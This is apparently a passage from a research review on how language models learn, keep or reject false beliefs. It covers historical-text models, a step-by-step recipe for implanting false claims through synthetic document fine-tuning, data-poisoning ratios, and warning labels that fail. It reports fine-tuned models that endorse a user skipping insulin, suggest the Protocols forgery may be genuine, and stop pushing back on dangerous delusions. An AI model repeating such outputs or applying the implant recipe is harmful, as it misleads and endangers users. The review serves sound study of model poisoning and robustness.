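The published tests of these models' time limits cover events and vocabulary rather than theories. Luo and colleagues measured how many bits each model needed to predict descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM needed 1.24 bits per byte of text for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise with nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, steepest for the 1950s and 1960s. Kocur compared words, and the largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for words from after 1918 than for older ones.

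Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events and give their years. The better-scoring of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions got 6.2% of the events before its cutoff fully right, and 0.1% of those after it. Talkie-1930 got 34.5% and 0%. TypewriterLM's low score on later events is fairly weak evidence that its training text was clean, because a model that could correctly explain so few of the earlier events would probably also fail to show most of any later information that had leaked in.

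One could extend such a test from events to theories by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "light travels through the ether" and to the modern claim, but wording alone can shift the result. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday multiple-choice questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from about 36% to 40%, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from about 66% to 54%. A fair test would have to express both theories in the same style, or it would again measure differences in style.

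*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader benchmark of 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions ask for facts as a reference book of the time would have given them, and others test whether a model declines to answer what nobody yet knew. Talkie-1930 came first in a comparison of the probabilities that open models gave to set answers. When models wrote their own answers, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, against 96.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

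A modern model whose training data includes later text can therefore imitate the period better than a model trained only on text from the period. These scores don't show which theories Talkie treats as true, because they group questions by task type and not by whether the answer has since turned out to be wrong. Underwood and colleagues also cite the historian Benjamin Breen, who found that training on nineteenth-century text doesn't necessarily give a model one coherent point of view. That is unsurprising, since some of the century's medical writers blamed epidemics on bad air and others blamed germs.

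The reports on TypewriterLM and Talkie-1930 don't include the models' answers about the ether, heredity, racial theories or the causes of disease. The closest material concerns prejudice and morals. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), Talkie completed sentences on contested subjects, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. After 121 people spent a session predicting its answers, their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7.

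Such attitudes may rest on theories about race or sex, but a model can copy the attitude from its sources without learning the theory behind it. Yakura and colleagues also caution that a model's answers don't establish what people of the time believed. They selected one completion per sentence, favouring the position the model took most often, so the experiment doesn't show how consistent its views were.

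The physics versions of GPT-1900 wouldn't help with racial theories. They are built on *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which the developer trained on conversations after removing strong opinions, political positions and moral judgements that were out of place for the period.

### Can such a model reach a later theory?

A model trained only on old physics could, in principle, show whether consistency pressure can overturn a false belief system from within. Experiments before 1905 had already produced results that accepted theories could not explain. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could find general relativity on its own. Levine and colleagues repeat the question but report no attempt to answer it.

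GPT-1900's developer used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a version called *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* to reason about observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics. One such observation is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in a way that a pure wave theory cannot explain. The model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics fails, and it scored 0.58 on the developer's physics evaluation.

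That score is hard to count as a discovery. The task presents the model with the conflict, so it doesn't have to notice one. Rewarding better explanations also gives the model information about which explanations are right, and whoever designs the reward already knows the later physics. This version also seems to descend from the standard GPT-1900, since its description lists a base model trained on 22 billion tokens. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base of that size includes some text from after 1900. The developer has since trained a separate line of models only on pre-1900 text, which would make a cleaner starting point. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was meant to learn Lorentz's theory of the electron but not relativity, which would suit a test on the ether.

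Modern models can't substitute for models trained only on historical text, because they may recall the answer from their training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model five pairs of explanations and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. Three pairs came from the history of science, and two were invented as controls. The model chose correctly in 87% of trials when the text named the episode, but in only 48%, about the rate expected by chance (50%), when the researchers disguised the names and kept the statistics.

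The exception was the pair that set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether, which the model got right all twelve times even when it was disguised. The model may have recognised the physics without the names, or preferred that answer for some unrelated reason. Repeating one question twelve times can't show which.

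## Implanted false claims that conflict with established facts

Old astronomy books combine a style, a vocabulary and hundreds of claims, so it is hard to tell which of these changed a model's answers. Other researchers therefore choose one false claim, usually about something a finished model already gets right, and train the model on text that treats the claim as true. They know how the model answered beforehand and how much false text they added, so they can measure what happens at a contact point.

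### From a false claim to 40,000 documents

*Synthetic document fine-tuning* is further training on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, normally one per copy of the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
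2. Have a language model list types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them once.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without this step, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict all this text, as in its original training.

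The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 40,000 generated documents per claim. Each document was about 500 tokens long, so the set for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost around $80 to generate.

The description in the first step also answers awkward questions in advance. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the Earth's year might have a different length, so the description can include a reason why it doesn't. Each implant is therefore a small, coherent system of false claims rather than a single false statement.

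Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. Documents that agreed closely with the description and stated the claim directly worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn errors well when the errors follow a rule. Realism made little difference, and attributing the claims to real institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. But every document supported the claim, so none offered a conflicting account from a more reliable source.

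### Tests of 24 false claims

The researchers sorted the claims by how plausible they seemed, then ran three groups of tests. For most of the answers, another language model judged whether each one fitted the false account or the true one. The scores exclude answers that the judging model found ambiguous.

The first group tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it, for instance when writing software or making a rough numerical estimate. In the second group, the researchers challenged the claim by telling the model that it had just learned something false, asking it to find the error in a passage stating the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The third group used truth probes, simple classifiers that score a statement as true or false based on a model's internal activations.

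| Class of claim | Claims | Example | Used in practical tasks | Error found in a passage stating it | Caught by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | The American tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect | Usually | Seldom | None |
| Earlier event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Usually | Seldom | 2 of 5 |
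| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Seldom | All |
| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | More often | All |

An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most implanted claims as true and the corresponding facts as false, except among the egregious claims. The stricter probe in the last column was also trained on implanted claims, so it could use any difference between them and genuine knowledge. It distinguished most implanted claims from genuine knowledge, but the difference it used may not be disbelief. For example, the generated documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on that.

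Two other methods worked less well. Putting the false claim in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) often got the model to use it, but the model tended to drop it when challenged. Editing the network's weights directly with AlphaEdit mostly failed to make the model use the claim at all.

### From a cake recipe to a maintenance budget

One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F (about 230°C) for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). The invented practice also includes frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. One variant of the method trains on generated conversations, and in one of these a user asks for reading on professional baking. The reply presents 450°F as the settled standard, attributes a dark crust and quick rising to the heat, and cites a real baking textbook.

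After training, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on oven temperature but don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or safety rules for a commercial bakery. They also asked it to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Slocum and colleagues explain that this estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The trained model's estimate relied on a temperature of 450°F.

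It's not clear how much of this is reasoning. Some of the 40,000 documents about hot ovens may well mention wear and tear, and the model could be repeating them. When the researchers kept the number of documents fixed but made them more varied, the claim affected answers to indirect questions much more, while answers to direct questions hardly changed. They take this to mean that varied documents force the model to connect the claim with the rest of its knowledge. But varied documents also cover more of the claim's consequences explicitly, which would produce the same result.

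Other results are harder to explain as models repeating their training documents. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently weaken the false claims either. The researchers implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. The model switched between the false claim and the true one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

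But this test included only two of the nine egregious claims, the cake recipe and a supposed habit among programmers of marking code for reviewers to ignore. Neither conflicts with a law of nature or a major historical event, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning would expose the false law of gravity or the claim that Western intelligence services invented the Berlin Wall.

### Where the implants are brittle

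The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false, so training had evidently not erased the correct law. A request to find an error may make the model answer like a fact-checker, and the fact-checkers in its original training text give the inverse square law. If so, the model has kept both laws and uses one or the other depending on context, much as De Bernardis's model combined medieval prose with modern astronomy.

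Egregious claims were weaker in other ways. When the researchers showed a model the full true and false accounts side by side, it rarely chose the false one. Repeating an egregious claim in the system prompt after training made the model less likely to go along with it, perhaps because this drew attention to how odd the claim was. Egregious claims also needed more text, and kept getting stronger up to 40,000 documents, while plausible ones took hold after 2,000 to 10,000. For the claim about programmers, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated documents, instead of once on 40,000, cut the share of false answers from 80% to 50%.

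*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also concludes from such results that implanting a belief sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible. It suggests that how much a belief varies with context depends mostly on its content and not on how the model acquired it.

This looks like consistency pressure, in which a claim is harder to implant because it conflicts with established facts. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a two-way choice was a good predictor of how well the implant would work, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. But that probability could be low for a false version of the inverse square law either because the true law fits a great deal of other physics or because the original training text states it many times. Repetition alone could make the law hard to dislodge,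 even if the model never compared it with anything else. Separating the two explanations would require comparing facts that appear equally often in the training text but differ in how many other facts depend on them.

Direct tests of contradiction give less support to consistency pressure. When Slocum and colleagues showed models outside facts that contradicted the implanted claim, the models mostly kept the claim, often replying vaguely that the matter needed a more nuanced understanding. Models with plausible implanted claims also kept them in the debates, but some of the opposing arguments were poor. In a published debate about the Kansas vote, the opponent argues that a margin of 52% to 48% is too narrow to change the law at once, but never mentions that voters rejected the amendment, with 59% against.

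Giving the models a document reduced false answers more than arguing with them did. When the researchers inserted a made-up web search that returned the true account, false answers dropped sharply. However, for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false account shifted the original model, which had not been trained on the false claims, by a comparable amount. The models seem to have followed whatever authoritative text was in the prompt, rather than detecting a conflict between an implanted claim and their other knowledge.

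A model could also keep giving false answers because it is role-playing. To test this, the researchers compared the implanted models with a model told to pretend the claim was true, in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. The pretending model dropped subtle falsehoods and false claims about earlier events much more often, so role-play is a poor explanation for those implants. The comparison is weaker evidence against role-play for egregious claims.

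### How much false text flips a fact

All of Slocum's generated documents supported the false claims. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, mixed true and false versions of the same facts in varying proportions. They paired simple questions with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. Each fact appeared in several styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. The experiments used 52 of these facts and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Training continued for about 12,000 steps on this text alone.

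| False share of the new text | Test answers that gave the planted falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for cases where at least 50% of the text is false, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%. Most of the remaining answers were correct or matched neither option, and the share matching neither stayed at roughly 25% to 35% as the amount of false text increased. The models therefore gave more planted answers and fewer correct ones, without becoming noticeably more undecided.

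These rates are close to what frequency matching would give. With 10% false text, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 64% of questions correctly and 8% with the planted falsehood, so about 11% of the answers in these two groups were false. With 50% false text, the reported ranges imply that between 36% and 51% of such answers were false. The proportions in the new text therefore seem to have largely determined the answers. If the models' original training still had much influence, correct answers should have been much more common than false ones when the new text was evenly split.

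Churina and colleagues found that models' answers shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised or dated ones, which seems to count against the idea that well-established knowledge resists falsehood. However, the wrong answers in this experiment were close to the right ones, and replacing Paris with Marseille conflicts with far less other knowledge than changing the law of gravity. The training was also harsher because it included only the wrong answers.

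Individual facts tended to flip suddenly after a long stretch with little change. When all the text was false, the shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or at most about a million tokens across 52 facts.

The researchers estimated which answer each layer favoured to find where in the network the change occurs. In the 3-billion-parameter model, roughly the last third of the layers favoured the falsehood most strongly. When the question was which animal runs fastest, earlier layers still favoured the cheetah over the planted answer, the tiger. Copying activations from an unaltered version of the model restored up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. This shows where the falsehood takes effect, but not that the altered model still stores the correct answer, because the copied activations may have supplied it.

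### Damage to other knowledge

Churina and colleagues also report that false text damaged commonsense reasoning. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41, depending on the share of false text. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.58 to between 0.31 and 0.37.

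The researchers' own control experiment casts doubt on whether the falsehoods caused the decline. When they trained the smaller of these two models on the same amount of text without planted errors, its score still fell by 0.15 to 0.17 in the later stages, compared with an average drop of 0.12 to 0.16 with false text. The decline also didn't grow with the share of false text, and both models did slightly better on average when all of the text was false than when only a tenth was. Long training on a narrow set of short texts is enough to explain the smaller model's decline. The larger model declined further, but the researchers report no such control for it.

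Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, barely changed. Training on wrong capitals and atomic numbers seems not to have made the models less truthful in general, unlike training Alpaca on the false answers used by Joshi and colleagues. However, both models scored only about 0.25 to begin with, so their scores had limited room to fall.

The evidence is better for damage close to the planted fact. After training on the claim that helium has atomic number 4, a 7-billion-parameter model explained that helium has four protons in its nucleus. Helium has two, but the atomic number is the number of protons, so the second error follows from the first. The prompt gave the wrong answer and asked for the reasoning behind it, so a model that normally answers correctly might have given the same explanation. It could also be the beginning of a coherent false system, in which the model adjusts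 one fact to fit another. With further training, such explanations broke down into repetition while the wrong answers remained.

The falsehoods also transferred to another language, though less clearly than in Slocum's tests. Correct answers became less common in both English and Russian, but the English answers converged on the planted falsehood, while more of the Russian ones matched neither the correct answer nor the falsehood. Slocum's model was at least ten times larger and was trained on far more text about each claim, and either factor could explain the different results.

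### Related and unrelated beliefs in small models

Another experiment measured the spread of false claims more systematically, using Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The researcher implanted three claims separately: the false baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that mathematical results depend on location. A truth probe scored statements from 0 to 1 before and after training. For each claim, 20 statements described things that would be more likely if it were true, such as schools revising their science curricula after the planet's discovery, and another 20 negated those statements.

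| Implanted claim | Model | Change in the claim itself | Change in expected consequences | Change in their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Baking instructions | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics depends on location | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
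| Mathematics depends on location | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the expected consequences became more credible for all three claims. In the larger model, this happened only for mathematics, even though the baking claim itself had risen considerably. The smaller model's scores for unrelated statements also changed, while the larger model's stayed mostly the same. The wider spread in the smaller model may therefore partly reflect a less precise update rather than better reasoning about consequences. The dwarf planet claim is not very informative, because the probe's score for it was already 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one before any training.

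The larger model's precision protects unrelated facts, but it also means that a model can learn a falsehood without updating related beliefs, and so fail to detect the contradictions that might expose it. However, Slocum's 70-billion-parameter model did apply its implanted claims to related questions, so the evidence doesn't show that propagation steadily weakens as models get larger. The two experiments also used different measures, one based on the content of written answers and the other on a probe's scores.

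The same experiment tested whether the models still separated plain truths from plain falsehoods. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the average gap between the scores of true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on the false claims. Training on ordinary dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning, with no planted falsehoods, reduced it to 0.75. As with HellaSwag, some of the apparent harm may therefore come from training on an unusual kind of text rather than from the falsehoods.

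### One claim in a finished model

The implanted claims most like astrology or conspiracy theories have some internal structure. In the Berlin Wall story, Western agencies invented the wall in 1961 and had a real one built in late 1989, after staged celebrations, as evidence for the lie, which would explain the photographs and ruins. But the story is a single plot, with no related theories that share its vocabulary and assumptions. Slocum and colleagues say their work leaves open the question of larger, interconnected belief systems. Churina's falsehoods don't support one another, since the claim that Marseille is the capital of France has no bearing on which animal runs fastest.

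*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains a model to accept whatever claims its prompt lists, and compares it with 25 models that each learned one false fact from 10,000 documents. This training made the model more convincing than ordinary prompting did, but under repeated challenge it abandoned the claims more easily than the models trained on a single fact.

The order of training matters too. A model sees astrology throughout its original training, alongside rebuttals, and can learn which writers believe it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the model sees the falsehood last and without rebuttals. Synthetic textbooks, news reports and research papers all repeat it, so the model can't learn to associate it with one type of writer. Implanted claims are therefore probably more likely than astrology to appear in ordinary answers. Astrology may be harder to remove,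 however, because the model has had all of its training to connect it with other text.

Krestnikov used chained verification to build connections into training from scratch. A comparable test on an already trained model would train one copy on a connected system of false claims and another on an equal number of unrelated false claims, with the same share of rebuttals in each. If the connected claims persisted more, or did more harm to the model's knowledge of related facts, coherence would be the likely reason.

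## Fine-tuning on pseudoscience and on text labelled as false

The documents that Slocum and colleagues generated contained no signs that their claims might be false, but text about pseudoscience often contains them. Wellness writers have a recognisable style, and people who debunk a claim say outright that it is wrong. A model could use either signal to represent pseudoscience separately from what it has learned about the world, and experiments in 2026 tested both.

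### A hundred answers about food safety

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on answers to 100 questions about food safety. One question asks what makes bacteria grow faster in perishable food. Each copy saw the same questions with a different set of answers:

- The scientific answers are textbook prose about temperature, acidity and growth rates.
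- The pseudoscientific answers hold that a food's life force matters more than its temperature, and that the senses are a better guide than a thermometer.
- The styled answers keep to accurate facts but read like a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and wholesome food.

GPT-4.1 was also the judge, scoring the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, in the manner of wellness culture). The table shows the original model's score and how much each kind of training changed it.

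| Topic | Original score | Scientific | Accurate, wellness style | Pseudoscientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Alternative medicine | 0.12 | −0.06 | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| General science | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Religion | 0.16 | −0.11 | +0.49 | +0.82 |
| Fashion | 0.25 | −0.17 | +0.43 | +0.73 |
| Parenting | 0.28 | −0.21 | +0.31 | +0.63 |
| Architecture | 0.24 | −0.18 | +0.55 | +0.73 |
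| Hiring | 0.16 | −0.12 | +0.47 | +0.79 |
| Gardening | 0.17 | −0.11 | +0.45 | +0.73 |
| Pet care | 0.20 | −0.14 | +0.37 | +0.76 |
| Weather | 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.42 | +0.87 |
| History | 0.11 | −0.08 | +0.35 | +0.86 |
| Hobbies and games (control) | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

Adding the shifts to the original scores gives the pseudoscientific model a score between 0.90 and 1.00, near the top of the scale, on every topic. The differences between rows in the last column therefore mostly reflect GPT-4.1's original scores.

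The control row casts some doubt on the scale. Its questions are about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and give a model little chance to say anything pseudoscientific. Scores on the same questions barely changed in parallel experiments on political slant, but here they changed a lot, and the styled model ended up at 0.61 on hobbies and 0.59 on health. The judge was evidently responding to tone as well as to false claims. The styled model's scores changed least on general science, where answers are most likely to be plainly right or wrong.

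### From insulin to politics

Other tests depend less on tone. Graham and colleagues wrote 40 prompts in which a user describes a delusion or a dangerous plan, such as skipping chemotherapy, and had the judge score how firmly the model pushed back. They also tested the model's mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and its political extremity with two sets of 85 prompts.

| Test | Original GPT-4.1 | Scientific | Accurate, wellness style | Pseudoscientific |
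|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback against dangerous delusions (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| GSM8K problems solved | 94.6% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 78.4% |
| Extremity on right-wing prompts (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Extremity on left-wing prompts (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Extreme answers to neutral questions about groups and topics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% |

When a user blamed type 1 diabetes on blocked chakras and described skipping insulin, the pseudoscientific model agreed and wrote that the pancreas "remembers its true ancient function" once energy flows freely. The styled model was milder. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, it called the user's wish to take decisive action understandable, whereas the original model firmly corrected the mistake.

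The styled model dropped to 0.58, but another of Graham's models fell further, to 0.51, after training on 62 business and finance answers with a free-market slant. So some of the loss of pushback may come from fine-tuning on a small set of confident, helpful advice on any subject, rather than from the wellness voice.

The political results are stranger, because the training answers were about food. Asked about the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, the pseudoscientific model suggested that it might be genuine. It also dismissed accounts of the Soviet gulag as Western distortion. Few people hold both views, but both reject an established account, and this rejection was also the most predictable part of the conspiracy texts described earlier.

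Many of these prompts state an extreme opinion and invite the model to agree, so they partly measure how readily it agrees. But the last row of the table comes from eight neutral questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", each answered 20 times. Most of the pseudoscientific model's answers still contained extreme views.

### A credulous character, a damaged model or a set of beliefs

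One explanation is that the model infers a persona from the training answers, a credulous person who distrusts experts, and then answers everything as that person would. The styled version is the most useful evidence here because its facts were accurate, yet training on it still made the model more lenient towards other people's false claims. It is an imperfect control because its answers also drop technical detail and add a first-person narrator with kitchen habits. But those changes also alter the speaker, so they fit the same explanation.

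Graham and colleagues also tried *few-shot prompting*, in which they put five of the styled answers in the model's prompt as examples instead of training it on them. This raised the credulity score by 0.14 on health questions and 0.16 on alternative medicine, compared with 0.49 and 0.48 after fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 therefore already associated the wellness voice with credulity before fine-tuning, which made the association much stronger. The size of the gap isn't very informative, though, because five examples in a prompt are much less exposure than 100 answers seen four times each. Graham and colleagues published no such comparison for the pseudoscientific version.

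General damage might explain the behaviour of the model that lost 16 points in mathematics, since it may have lost other abilities too, but it doesn't explain the behaviour of the styled model, whose mathematics was intact. Behaviour can also change broadly without much damage. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile). After training on the most absurd mathematics, more than 60% were, although the model's general ability barely declined.

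The persona could even explain the loss of mathematical ability, since someone who trusts their senses over a thermometer may not work carefully through a word problem either, but nobody has tested this.

The remaining possibility is that the model learned a system of beliefs. A hundred answers about keeping food fresh are unlikely to have taught it about chakras, which it must have known about from its original training. Fine-tuning seems to have made a familiar kind of writer more likely, much as De Bernardis's old astronomy books made medieval prose more likely. The model agreed with both the far right and apologists for Stalin, which suggests that this writer has no consistent doctrine. One could test this by offering the model two incompatible quack remedies for the same illness. It should reject at least one if it believes in a particular system, but would recommend both if it is merely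 credulous.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's beliefs and character can change separately. After training on wrong answers, their model stated similar falsehoods when it wrote freely, but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. They then implanted 12 false outcomes of real events using two kinds of training answers. The first kind simply asserted the false outcome. The second kind came from a model that had been given a coherent story about a world where that outcome was true. Training on the second kind displaced the true fact more thoroughly, according to a truth probe, and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

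On this evidence, training on a coherent falsehood is more likely to replace a fact, while training on a bare one tends to leave the fact in place and change the character the model adopts. The pseudoscientific food model looks more like a case of changed character, given how far its behaviour spread, but Graham and colleagues didn't measure what it still treated as true.

The persona explanation seems the best of the three, though a persona needn't be a consistent character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports it for models that narrow training has made broadly harmful. It found an internal feature for a toxic persona that controls the behaviour. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that some such models give harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. Graham and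 colleagues say on their conference poster that they don't yet know the mechanism. They also repeated the food training on Gemma-3, a smaller open model, and found only small shifts, though that test scored political leaning rather than credulity.

### Training on warnings

The styled food answers presented accurate facts in a suspect voice, while other experiments have attached explicit warnings to false claims. Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers on their generated documents weakened belief only in the egregious claims. In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues tested much heavier warnings and named the result *Negation Neglect*.

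They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate textbook on Python programming. They generated thousands of documents that treated each claim as true, and added several sentences before and after each document stating that its contents were entirely false. They then used synthetic document fine-tuning to train a separate copy of a large Qwen model on each claim, and asked each copy 50 questions, some direct and some indirect.

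| What the model received | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the same documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true account | 39.9% |
| Training on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims only) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

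The warnings made almost no difference in training, although the model mostly understood them when the same documents were in its prompt. Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help either. Labels such as "fiction", or a statement that the claim had a 3% chance of being true, also failed on a smaller Qwen model, where belief rose from 12% to above 97%. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) repeated the test with an 8-billion-parameter model, which identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time after training on labelled text.

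A model that can use a warning to answer a question can still learn the false claim during training, when its task is to predict the rest of the document. The few sentences of warning are followed by paragraphs about Sheeran's sprint training and his medal, and the model predicts them better once it links his name with the gold. Ideally, it would learn the link only for pages that open with a warning and deny the claim everywhere else.

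Mayne and colleagues found that training can reach such a solution but doesn't stay there. They trained a model on labelled documents stating that Vesuvius erupted in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. The model learned to deny the claim in conversation, and models trained this way predicted new labelled documents exactly as well as models trained without the denials. When the researchers removed the denials and continued training, belief in the eruption quickly rose. Believing the claim therefore doesn't lower the training loss, yet the model drifts towards belief. The researchers call this an inductive bias and don't establish its origin.

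This is some evidence against the idea that models learn to separate truth from falsehood by modelling who is speaking, because a page-long warning is a very clear cue about the source. The warning may fail because few web pages look like this, so the model has had little training in drawing conclusions from such warnings. However, a small attempt to teach the model what the format means gave mixed to negative results.

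### Labels that do work

The clearest success came from plain denials such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100 metres", which contain no sentence presenting the false claim as true. Belief in these claims stayed at or near zero, except for the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, is a dentist. After reading many times that he isn't one, the model denied it in open questions but still tended to fill a blank after his name with "dentist", because the repeated denials had associated the word with him. When the researchers stopped training on the words related to dentistry, the belief rate fell from 7% to 1.6%.

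In an informal follow-up, flatly stating that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author, or quoting a credible expert who called the claim false, reduced belief significantly. Real debunking often takes this form. However, the test covered only one claim, and the experimenter later attributed most of the difference to phrasing. Labels that mentioned athletics or medals worked better than blanket denials, whoever the speaker was, so the model may have learned only to disbelieve that one claim.

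The same detail may help to explain the original failure. Penman quotes a typical warning, which refers to "the described achievement" and never mentions Sheeran or a race. It tells the model that something false is coming without telling it what. Several methods that do work announce the claim itself:

- In a short unpublished test, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and didn't train the model to predict that paragraph. The reply still contained the whole false document, but the model came away with no belief in it.
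- *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* placed each false claim in a tag before the documents about it. The model trained this way kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on false documents without the tag lost.
- Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did something similar with behaviour. A training prompt that asks for an unwanted trait makes the trait much rarer when the prompt is absent. They suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less need to change the model as a whole.

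If that explanation carries over to facts, a label is useful when it lets the model predict the false text without believing it. The label doesn't have to deny the text, and a generic denial isn't enough.

A source's name can also help if the model has seen the source proved right or wrong. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training text agreed with one outlet more often. The models learned to repeat that outlet's answers. Nobody told them which outlet was more reliable, so they must have inferred it from the other text. Bengio's plan to store most text as "someone wrote X" requires a model to infer sources' reliability on a far larger scale.

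Penman's own method uses a small added network, trained in advance, to alter the updates that a document makes to the model, so that the model learns the content as fiction. The model then flagged the false content about 91% of the time, with no warnings in the documents and no measurable loss of ability. Training the model to imitate a copy that had been told the text was fictional worked about as well on the two claims tested. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand which documents are false, and Penman tested them only on a model with 8 billion parameters.

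### What this means for debunking

Many articles about pseudoscience resemble the labelled documents. A writer explains for several paragraphs what homeopaths or astrologers believe, in their own terms, and then adds that there is no evidence for it. If original training worked like these fine-tuning runs, a model would learn the claims from such an article but not that they are false. It would be safer to write "Mars in the tenth house doesn't make anyone ambitious" than to describe the effect at length and reject it at the end. Giving the true explanation as well should help, since it more than halved belief in Mayne's tests, though a good deal remained.

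Retracted scientific papers are a natural example, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a notice. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. They couldn't rule out that the model had also been trained on copies from before the retraction.

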